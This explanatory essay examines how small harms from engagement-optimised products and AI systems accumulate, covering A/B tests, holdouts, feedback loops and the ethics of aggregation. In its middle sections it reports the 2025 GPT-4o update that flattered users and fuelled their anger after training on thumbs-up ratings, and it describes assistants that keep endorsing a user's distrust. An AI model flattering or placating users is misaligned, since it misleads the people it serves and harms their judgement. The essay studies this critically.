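Harm to well-being is even harder to detect, because the company has to survey people to measure it. If an update lowers well-being by 0.002 SD, the company would need survey answers from nearly 4 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Twenty such updates would lower well-being by 0.04 SD, and comparing people who had received all twenty with people who had received none would need only about 10,000 answers per group.

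Hidden harms add up this way only if the updates that win tests tend to cause them. If half of the twenty updates raised well-being by 0.002 SD and half lowered it by the same amount, the effects would cancel out. The risk is greater where the most engaging content is also lower in quality. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that many participants at an earlier industry workshop had found this pattern. For example, a 2019 internal analysis at Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring system. A company that launched every update that raised engagement would therefore tend to show more of those posts. Most platforms counter this by also giving weight to quality.

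### Twenty gains of 0.15%

Even a very successful update can have a small effect. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) reported that the largest ranking update so far to Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, had raised sessions (roughly, visits to the app) by 0.15%. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) confirms the figure. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, added that the update had done particularly well on reshares and time spent, but gave no numbers for either.

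Instagram has 2 billion daily users. If each opened the app once a day, a 0.15% rise in visits would add 3 million a day.

Suppose Meta launched twenty updates that each raised sessions by 0.15%. Together they would raise sessions by about 3% (1.0015²⁰ ≈ 1.03). The real total would probably be lower if the 0.15% figures came from the tests that decided the launches. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that companies pick the updates that score best, and some of those scored well by luck. If the true gains averaged 0.1%, the total would be about 2%.

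This calculation shows growth in use but doesn't measure harm, because people might be glad they watched the videos on those extra visits or might regret it. Li called reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching", while TechSpot wrote that the recommendations keep people "hooked". The session figure is consistent with both descriptions.

A 0.15% gain also explains little of Instagram's recent growth. Li said that time spent on Instagram had risen by a double-digit percentage in a year, largely because of better recommendations. It would take 64 such gains to reach even 10%, so the growth must also reflect longer visits, new users or many other updates.

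### When a longer test changes the verdict

Google found that showing more adverts can look profitable in a short test and still be a mistake. More adverts bring more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them. If extra adverts raise clicks by 5% and users then become 8% less willing to click, total clicks end up about 3% lower than before.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe measuring this learning at Google. They showed one group of users a different selection of adverts for about three months, then gave that group and the comparison group identical pages. Any difference in how readily the groups then clicked had to come from learning. To follow the learning as it happened, they also showed the new selection to a fresh random group each day and compared its clicks with those of the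 long-exposed group.

People became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the adverts they had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a paper by Hohnhold and his co-authors, measures quality by how relevant an advert is and how good the page behind it is. Google cut the number of adverts in its mobile search by about 50% over two years, and the researchers say both users and the business benefited.

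Sigerson and colleagues list several other cases in which the early result was misleading.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
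| Facebook removed some quality checks from a test group's ranking | Posts viewed rose by about 0.4% after a month | After two years, the group was less active |

Other notification tests had similar results. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no fall in engagement, by choosing those most likely to make a difference. In the production test in *Should I send this notification?* (2022), raising the notification limit slightly increased the number of daily users, so a team that looked only at that number would have sent more notifications, even though people opened a smaller share of those they received.

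These cases are probably not typical. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-term ones. Netflix would have made the same decision at two weeks as at two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft had found no test in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction. Participants expected reversals mainly when a company changes how it scores quality, charges gamers too aggressively or experiments with prices.

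But companies tend to stop disappointing tests early, and there is little systematic public evidence about what happens after that. The workshop was also about business outcomes, and an update can permanently raise retention while leaving users worse off.

An effect can change a lot in size over time even when its sign stays the same. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test captures only about 15% of the final effect.

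#### How a successful test can hide a decline

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that an update can improve retention during a test but eventually make it worse. This can happen when the update helps one kind of user and hurts another.

Suppose a service gains 1,000 occasional users and 100 loyal users every month. Half of the occasional users and 95% of the loyal ones stay from one month to the next, so the service has about 2,000 of each. An update raises retention among occasional users to 56% but lowers it among loyal users to 93%. A one-month test would show overall retention rising from 72.5% to 74.5%.

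| Months after launch | Occasional users | Loyal users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 2,120 | 1,960 | 4,080 |
| 3 | 2,225 | 1,888 | 4,113 |
| 9 | 2,271 | 1,726 | 3,997 |
| Eventually | 2,273 | 1,429 | 3,701 |

The service grows for three months and then shrinks to about 7% below where it started. Keeping slightly more occasional users adds little because they leave soon anyway, but loyal users' average stay falls from 20 months to about 14.

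### Long-running comparison groups

Many companies keep a holdout, a random group of users who don't receive new changes for months or years. Comparing them with everyone else measures the combined effect of many updates, which separate tests cannot do. Spotify often leaves 10% of users on the old version for several weeks after a launch to measure, for example, retention after six weeks. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* treats a long-running Facebook holdout as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

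Holdouts could also detect gradual harm, if companies surveyed the people in them. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2018 Facebook asked 100,000 people about their general well-being, comparing a holdout with people who had received six months of changes meant to favour "meaningful social interaction". It found no difference. If the two groups were the same size, the survey could have detected a change of about 0.02 SD, half the loss in the hypothetical example of twenty updates. The result is fairly good evidence against a large hidden harm from those particular changes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking changes typically affect well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months.

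Companies more often use holdouts to measure daily users, views and content quality. Holdouts are also expensive to maintain and withhold improvements from the people in them. When a company keeps adding updates for everyone else, the comparison shows the combined effect of the updates but not the effect of each one.

### Signals other than engagement

Companies can also change what they optimise. Long-term results from Facebook and YouTube suggest that giving weight to quality can eventually make up for an initial loss of engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe also surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time.

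One platform said its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with their real answers. This accounts for only 4% of the variation, though such predictions can still be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, using them to rank political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

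Few people use settings that let them control their own feeds unless those settings are on by default. When Instagram let people choose to hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Hiding likes reduced reports of negative comparison with other people by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

Companies add these signals to the ranking mostly because doing so improves retention. Retention is itself a proxy, since people also return to an app out of habit or because their friends are there.

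### Habits, tastes and retraining

Products also change the people who use them. Someone who opens an app whenever a notification arrives may start opening it without one. Someone who sees many cooking videos may come to enjoy cooking. These changes aren't bad in themselves, but they make past behaviour harder to interpret because the product helped to produce it. Hohnhold and colleagues' advert tests are unusually clear evidence of such changes, since the groups behaved differently even when they saw the same pages.

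A recommender trains on behaviour that its earlier recommendations influenced. Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of cooking videos and political arguments, and a user clicks on 10% of the cooking videos and 12% of the arguments. If the system divides the feed in proportion to the clicks each topic received, arguments make up about 55% of it after one round of training. They then get more clicks partly because there are more of them. After ten rounds they make up about 86%, although the user's tastes haven't changed.

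A system can prevent this by dividing clicks by the number of times it has shown each topic. It would then measure click rates of 12% and 10% every time, and the feed would stay at 55% arguments. But if seeing more arguments made the user more likely to click on them, the corrected system would still treat the new taste as one the user had always had.

#### Functional misalignment

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) combines these ideas into a general explanation of social media's harms. She defines "functional misalignment" as a systematic mismatch between the behaviour a system learns to predict and the goals those predictions should serve. She proposes three causes. Quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems learn mostly from those reactions. A system's choices then shape the behaviour it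 trains on next. Across millions of people, these loops produce effects nobody intended, such as hostility between groups.

The paper presents no new data, and the evidence it cites is stronger for some steps than for others. The MusicLab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, clearly demonstrated a feedback loop. When listeners saw songs ranked by earlier downloads, a few songs dominated, and different songs became popular in otherwise identical groups. A song's quality was a poor guide to its success. The ranking wasn't personalised, so popularity can diverge from quality without a sophisticated recommender.

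Lerman proposes that the same process lies behind rising polarisation and mental illness among teenagers, but this has not been established. She cites a study suggesting that TikTok showed more dieting content to users with eating disorders. The study can't show whether the recommendations worsened the disorders or responded to them, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes mental illness. Experiments that changed people's feeds found small effects on polarisation and no detectable effect on well-being, though they would have missed slow changes across a whole society.

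A platform could test the feedback loop directly by training one recommender on everything its users do and another only on their responses to randomly chosen posts. It would then give each recommender to a different group of users for a year and ask them whether their time was well spent.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Chatbots can go wrong in a similar way when companies train them on users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mistake in detail.

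OpenAI trains its chatbots to write answers that score well on several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

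The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the ChatGPT update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when test results look good.

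OpenAI's update that made its chatbot flatter users is one of the clearest documented cases of overoptimisation in a consumer product, because the company identified the proxy, a thumbs-up signal, and described how it failed. But OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of this signal from that of the other changes. The episode lasted only a few days because the flattery was obvious. A series of updates that each made the chatbot slightly more agreeable might have attracted much less attention.

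#### What flattery does to users

Denton, Davani and colleagues summarise recent research on this question in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026). One study, by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026), suggests that flattering chatbots make people less inclined to see their own responsibility in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that flattering AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time. If users also prefer flattering answers, as OpenAI's test results suggest, training on their approval would reward a chatbot for this kind of harm.

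Research on chatbot use in general is more mixed. Denton and colleagues cite a randomised study by Fang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that sustained use can contribute to loneliness and withdrawal. But they also cite De Freitas and colleagues (2026), who found that AI companions reduce loneliness. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but that doing so did not improve their well-being.

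### The case for "alignment myopia"

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, use the term "alignment myopia" for training that relies on what users prefer in the moment and gives too little weight to later consequences. For example, a student may prefer a chatbot that writes the essay to one that teaches essay writing, and a lonely person may prefer a companion that never disagrees. Denton and colleagues argue that repeated use could gradually weaken people's skills, relationships and confidence in their own judgement, and that ratings of single answers would never reveal this.

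They acknowledge that training on short-term approval is not the only cause of these risks. Several of the harms they discuss could come from any useful assistant, whatever its training rewarded. For example, they describe a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made the doctors more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. That loss would come from relying on the tool, as would the possible loss of skill among doctors who use polyp-detection software.

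Long-term effects are also hard to trace to a particular feature of a model, because chatbots are only one influence on people's lives. To isolate the effect of the training target, a company would need two versions of a chatbot that differ in little else. It could train one on users' immediate ratings and the other on what the same users say weeks later about whether the advice helped. It would then need to randomly assign people to the versions for several months and compare their skills, relationships and well-being. Denton and colleagues cite no experiment of this kind.

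## How small harms can and cannot be added together

Even a perfect experiment on a chatbot would only estimate its effect on the people who took part. Judging the product also requires working out the aggregate harm, which is the total loss across everyone affected, net of benefits and compared with a named alternative. Multiplying the average loss by the number of users gives the right total only if the losses are separate and simply add up, which is often not the case.

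### Five ways for small effects to combine

If *N* people each lose *h*, the total loss by simple addition is *N* × *h*. *Reasons and Persons*, a work of moral philosophy (Parfit, 1984), describes a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. If driving saves the commuter ten minutes, the others still lose about 33 minutes in total. The 819 million hours that people may have spent on reCAPTCHA is the same kind of sum. Addition is the right method if one person's loss doesn't depend on anyone else's and doubling the burden doubles the loss. A website could test the second condition by giving some visitors two puzzles instead of one and checking whether twice as many give up.

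Small chances add up in a similar way. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million, although a reactor has many parts that could each fail on any day. If they run such a risk a million times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) applies this to AI systems, whose rare failures become common when people use them millions of times.

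Within one person, effects can fade, pile up or feed on themselves. Suppose a chatbot makes someone slightly more dependent on its reassurance each week, by *h* = 0.1 units, and that the dependence already there carries over to the next week at a rate *ρ*:

dependence next week = *ρ* × dependence this week + *h*

| Carry-over rate *ρ* | What happens to existing dependence | Dependence after 52 weeks |
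|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half of it fades each week | 0.2 |
| 1 | It stays the same | 5.2 |
| 1.05 | It grows by 5% a week | 23.3 |

The same weekly push leads to results that differ more than 100-fold. A one-week test would measure *h* but not *ρ*. To estimate *ρ*, researchers have to follow the same people for months and preferably take the product away from a random half of them. The political effects of X's algorithm seemed to level off within seven weeks, which would fit a rate below 1.

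The evidence on chatbots is thinner. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports that the updated version of a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues found no significant effects from the type of chatbot or conversation people were assigned. Denton and colleagues cited this study as evidence that sustained use can contribute to loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

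Other harms appear only when a total crosses a threshold. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers the next order. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order should expect to add (1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken, just as if the butcher ordered each bird separately. In general, if one of *n* acts triggers a harm *B*, the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*.

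False alarms on a hospital ward may have a threshold too. If a nurse answers every alarm until the twentieth false one of the shift and then mutes the device, the first 19 waste a few minutes each, but the twentieth could lead to a patient's death. A hospital could look for such a threshold by plotting how often nurses respond against how many false alarms they have already had. The calculation changes when people know roughly how many false alarms there are. A ward with three per shift could safely add a fourth, while one more would make little difference on a ward with 40, because the nurse has already stopped responding. Barnett, in *No Free Lunch*, notes that some philosophers reject Kagan's approach to thresholds for a related reason, which is that it often permits people to do nothing when they seem obliged to act.

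Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same model, it is 1 in 10. Among a million such applicants, 100,000 would then be unable to borrow from any of the five, compared with 10 if the errors were independent. Each bank's error rate and the total number of wrongful refusals would be the same in both cases.

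Most real cases lie in between. If *k* banks share a decision for a proportion *c* of applicants and decide independently for the rest, and each wrongly refuses a proportion *p*, the chance that all of them refuse is:

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ᵏ

If five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, and their decisions are shared for only a fifth of applicants, about 2% of applicants would be wrongly refused by all five. Health systems ran a similar risk when their suppliers all trained software to predict cost. If one hospital's program ranked a sick patient too low, the next hospital's might well have done the same. An auditor could measure how correlated the errors are by running the same people through every institution's system and counting how many are failed by all of them. Sharing a system also has an advantage, since one correction can reach every institution that uses it.

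Benefits can cancel harms if the total is calculated as all gains minus all losses. A widely used product can then be harmless overall. But the total can also hide serious harm, because the gains and losses may fall on different people.

### An average that hides a harmed minority

Suppose a product slightly helps 98% of its users and badly hurts the other 2%. The table shows the result for 10,000 users.

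| | Users | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 9,800 | +0.1 | +980 |
| Harmed | 200 | −5 | −1,000 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | −0.002 on average | −20 |

An experiment that reported only the average would almost certainly find no effect. A second product that made every user 0.002 units worse off would have the same average and total effect, but nobody would be noticeably harmed. The two products call for different responses. If the maker of the first product could identify and protect the 200 people it harms, the total would change from a loss of 20 units to a gain of 980.

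Some null results from feed experiments are compatible with large harm to a few people. For example, Stray and colleagues' result for general well-being is compatible with an average fall of up to about 0.04 standard deviations (SD). If 2% of participants had each lost 1 SD and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 SD. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but the average result can't rule it out.

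Researchers can look for a harmed minority by comparing the whole spread of outcomes, since a product like the one in the table would push the worst-off users further down. They can also analyse groups that seem vulnerable. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with higher well-being for some, lower well-being for others and little or no difference for the rest, though the study did not establish cause. They also warn that badly designed subgroup analysis produces unreliable findings. A researcher who tests enough subgroups will find some differences by chance.

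### Parfit's harmless torturers

Statistics can show that 200 people lose while 9,800 gain, but not whether the gains make up for the losses. That depends partly on whether very small effects matter morally. Parfit used an example about torture to argue that they do.

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and the victim ends up in severe pain, although he cannot notice the effect of any single turn. The torturers then change their machines so that each presses one button, which turns the switch once for all thousand victims. Every victim suffers as much as before, but each torturer can now say that he has made nobody's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that they are acting just as wrongly as before, so an act can be wrong because of effects that nobody could notice.

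Parfit considers two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One is that each torturer causes a great deal of suffering, spread thinly across many victims. The other is that each belongs to a group that together causes severe pain. To separate these explanations, he imagines that only one torturer comes to work, on a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He is inclined to think this man acts wrongly too, but because he knows that many people disagree, he prefers to base his argument on what people do together.

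The choice of explanation affects which product harms count. If thinly spread suffering matters in itself, a company should count every second its product wastes. If the combined effect on each victim matters instead, a small loss counts when it is one of many that fall on the same people, as with the twenty updates that each lower well-being by 0.002 SD.

In a late talk, Parfit used a similar argument about time. Many people think it better to give one person an extra year of life than to give a million people an extra minute each. Suppose a million helpers each face this choice, and the same million people could benefit each time. If each helper gives a year to a different person, each person gains one year. If each helper instead gives all of them a minute, each person gains a million minutes, or nearly two years.

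The minutes matter more because they add up for the same people. This doesn't settle cases where they are spread across different people. According to a comment on the transcript, Anders Sandberg asked Parfit after the talk whether it matters morally that Apple laptops start up half a second slower. If 100 million owners each start their laptop once a day, together they lose about 580 years of time every year, or roughly seven lifetimes. But each owner loses only three minutes a year, and few people would compare the delay to seven deaths.

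### Can a harm be too small to notice?

Kagan doubts that anyone's pain can become imperceptibly worse. He argues that if a victim can't tell 777 switches from 778, the extra switch has increased the current but not the pain. He allows that other parts of well-being might change imperceptibly.

Parfit replies that people can be slightly wrong about their own pain. They may mind it a little more without noticing, just as they can't see a clock's hour hand move. He also argues that denying imperceptible changes has absurd results. If a crowd of very thirsty people share donated water, and no single drop can make anyone's thirst less painful, then adding drops one at a time can never help, and a full pint leaves people as thirsty as a tenth of a pint. According to Barnett, the philosopher Julia Nefsky objects that arguments of this kind would also support conclusions few people accept. Removing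 one hair never seems to make a man bald either, but few people conclude that there must be a precise hair whose removal makes him bald.

Barnett's argument avoids this objection. Ten thousand equally thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, each on a step with a canteen. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on. The traveller at the bottom proposes moving to the top while everyone else moves down a step. If losing one drop makes no difference, this harms nobody and greatly helps the traveller who moves up, so total suffering falls. But the same number of equally thirsty people are still drinking from the same canteens, so total suffering can't have fallen. Losing a drop must therefore make some difference to some of them.

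A harm too small for a person to notice is different from one too small for a study to detect. An average change of 0.03 SD might consist of shifts that nobody notices, or of large changes in a few people's lives. A harm can also be obvious while its cause is hidden, as in Parfit's example of a dose of radiation that leads to cancer many years later. A missed diagnosis is similar, because the patient will notice the illness but may never learn that software ranked them too low. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) considers the harder case of people who suffered slight and allegedly imperceptible harm from the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal.

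### Can many trivial burdens outweigh a grave one?

Someone can accept that small harms are real and still deny that enough of them would outweigh a death. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends such a view. Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save the one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle is to add up only relevant claims. Barnett explains that a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one roughly if a person may spare themselves the smaller harm instead of sparing someone else the larger. Most people think you may refuse to save a stranger's life if doing so would leave you bedridden, but not if it would give you a headache.

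Philosophers call such views limited aggregation. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends them against Joe Horton's argument that they give inconsistent verdicts when groups merge. For example, they could favor group A over group B and group C over group D, but favor B and D together over A and C together. Hart points out that counting every claim also has a problem, because enough fleeting itches could then outweigh a serious harm to one person.

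Barnett's staircase, an example with roots in Parfit's work, raises a further difficulty. If a large gain to the traveller at the bottom matters more than the loss of a drop by each of the others, it seems better to move that traveller to the top. But someone else is then at the bottom, with the same complaint. Repeating the move until everyone has had a turn would return all the travellers to where they started.

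The table shows which product harms each view would count.

| Harm | If every effect counts | If only noticeable effects count | Under limited aggregation, could many cases outweigh a death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six seconds lost to a reCAPTCHA test | Yes | Yes | No |
| A drop in mood too slight to notice | Yes | Only if many such drops become noticeable together | No |
| A needless follow-up colonoscopy | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
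| A year without needed care for several chronic illnesses | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A missed case of sepsis that proves fatal | Yes | Yes | It is itself a death |

These views can lead to different judgments of the same product. If the share of harmed users in the earlier example fell from 2% to 1%, the total effect would be about +490 units per 10,000 users. Someone who adds up all gains and losses would then approve of the product, but a supporter of limited aggregation could still object that gains of 0.1 are too small to set against losses of 5.

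Limited aggregation doesn't always count against the company, though. If no number of half-minute delays can outweigh a death, a school should set its weapons scanner to be very sensitive. But people often accept tiny risks of death to save time, for instance by driving a little faster. A pupil who compares a daily delay with their own very small risk of being attacked might reasonably prefer fewer searches. How sensitive the scanner should be depends on whether one compares the risks everyone faces beforehand or the losses people actually suffer.

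### The prevention paradox

In the 1980s the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. He called this the prevention paradox. It happens because many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk.

Suppose that among 100,000 people, 1,000 have a 10% risk of a heart attack and the other 99,000 have a 1% risk. The high-risk group will have 100 heart attacks and everyone else will have 990. Halving the risk in the high-risk group prevents 50. Cutting everyone's risk by a tenth prevents 109, although a typical person's risk falls only from 1% to 0.9%.

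The same reasoning can apply to a small drop in well-being. If well-being follows a bell curve and the lowest 5% of people are in serious distress, lowering everyone's well-being by 0.03 standard deviations would raise that share to about 5.3%. Among 100 million users, that is more than 300,000 additional people. But this assumes that people close to serious distress shift as much as everyone else, and that the shift is real. Doctors had strong evidence that blood pressure and cholesterol contribute to heart disease, whereas experiments on feeds have not detected any such shift in general well-being.

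### When does a small effect size matter?

In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that a baseball player's batting skill explains only about a third of 1% of the variation in whether he gets a hit on a single attempt. Over a season, though, skill matters a great deal. In 2019 the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer similarly argued for taking correlations as low as 0.05 seriously when their effects can build up.

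The mathematics supports them under certain conditions. If a trait has a correlation *r* with the result of one occasion, its correlation with the average of *n* occasions is:

*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*n*)

With a correlation of *r* = 0.05, the trait explains 0.25% of the variation on one occasion. Over 100 occasions, the correlation rises to 0.45 and the trait explains about 20%, because luck averages out while the trait's effect stays in the same direction.

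Farid Anvari and colleagues replied in 2023 that psychologists were now at risk of treating every small effect as potentially important. Some processes make effects larger over time, but others counteract them, as when people get used to something or change their behaviour to make up for a loss. Anvari and colleagues asked researchers who call an effect important to give reasons that others can check. The disagreement is largely about facts. In the chatbot example, the question is whether the carry-over rate is close to 1 or well below it.

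#### Bias multiplied by a billion

A more basic objection is that a small estimate may not reflect a real effect. A study's estimate is the true effect plus bias plus random error, and a larger sample shrinks the random error but not the bias. Suppose a product has no effect on well-being, but unhappy people use it slightly more, so a survey finds that users are 0.02 SD less happy than non-users. With 500,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of even 0.005 SD, so the result would be highly statistically significant. Multiplying it by a billion users would give an enormous total harm, even though the product caused none.

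In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported that in large surveys of teenagers, using digital technology was associated with slightly lower well-being, but so was regularly eating potatoes, nearly as strongly. Few people think potatoes make teenagers unhappy, and correlations this small can easily come from other differences between the teenagers.

Random assignment removes the most obvious source of bias, so a small effect in a feed experiment deserves more trust than an equally small correlation in a survey. Bias can still enter if people drop out of one group more than the other, or guess what the researchers hope to find. A small estimate is more convincing if it grows with the dose and if the same method finds no effect on an outcome the product couldn't have changed, such as users' height.

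### From large totals to collapse

The argument that small harms can add up to large totals rests on simple arithmetic and on measured losses per person. Li and colleagues add that people who assess AI safety are likely to overlook such harms because they focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for this tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use.

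One example is a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and acceptable, so a reviewer who checked the replies separately would find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, though, the assistant keeps endorsing the same interpretation.

Li and colleagues mainly argue that passing a test of single answers is not evidence of safety over months of use. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply that the untested harms are large. Li and colleagues don't claim that the pattern they describe is common or that repeated use is generally harmful, and they don't rank gradual harms above sudden catastrophes.

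In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) defends the much stronger claim that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until one more shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this the accumulative hypothesis. People who discuss existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline, usually imagine a decisive event instead, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

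Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust each other or their governments can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

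The hypothesis combines compounding with a threshold. Suppose AI does 1 unit of damage to institutions each year, society repairs 20% of the existing damage each year, and collapse occurs at 10 units. Damage levels off at 5, and society never collapses. With the same yearly harm but a repair rate of only 5%, damage rises towards 20 and passes 10 in the fourteenth year. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends on the claim that accumulated damage reduces society's ability to correct itself.

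Some research supports parts of this. Kasirzadeh cites cases in which a power station's failure spread through an electrical grid and small trading errors set off chains of automated responses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures can interact disastrously in complex, tightly connected systems even when each part seems to work as intended. Großmann describes research on a feedback loop in predictive policing, in which software sends more police to an area, the police record more crime there, and the software then sends still more.

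But these examples show that failures can spread, not that everyday harms from AI are wearing down civilisation. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from the collapse of past societies. She replies that the world is now far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Those connections make a global crisis more plausible, but they can also help countries send aid, and the world recovered from the worst of the pandemic. She also offers a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which humanity survives the catastrophe.

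Proxy metrics would account for only part of either version. Engagement ranking could contribute to distrust, but the scenario also relies on cyberattacks, biological weapons and government surveillance. These are mostly deliberate misuse, which better metrics would not prevent.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedback loops, test those models against history and find early warning signs. One possible sign is slower recovery. If damage is reducing society's capacity for repair, hospitals, markets and election offices should take longer to return to normal after each disruption of a similar size.

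## Estimates of the total harm and benefit

Nobody has calculated the total harm of proxy metrics across all the products that use them. The best available totals are for social media, because researchers can pay people to stop using a platform and then measure how they fare. But these experiments measure the effect of the whole platform, including friends' messages, advertisements and notifications, and only an unknown part of that effect comes from the ranking objective.

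Two imaginary platforms show how misleading the total can be. The scores are users' average well-being out of 100.

| | No platform | Platform as it is | Same platform, better objective | Effect of the platform | Loss from the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 50 | 53 | 55 | +3 | 2 |
| Platform B | 50 | 48 | 49 | −2 | 1 |

Paying people to quit would measure only the effect of each platform as a whole, not of its choice of proxy. Platform A would look beneficial and Platform B harmful, although A's choice of proxy does its users twice as much harm as B's.

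### Paying people to quit

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. The researchers then randomly chose some of the 1,661 users who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

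People who quit Facebook for four weeks freed about an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television. Their well-being rose by 0.09 SD. Their political views became less polarised by 0.16 SD, but their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 SD. Afterwards, they used Facebook about a fifth less than people who had never stopped.

A much larger study took place before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the same collaboration with Meta as the feed experiments. The researchers paid some participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Political polarisation and voter turnout barely changed. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) later reported the results on mood.

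| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,661 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time off the platform | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| What the study measured | Index of well-being | Index of happiness, depression and anxiety | Index of happiness, depression and anxiety |
| Improvement | 0.09 SD | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |

Quitting Facebook seemed to help mainly people over 35, and quitting Instagram mainly women under 25. The researchers treated these differences as exploratory because they had divided the sample in several ways.

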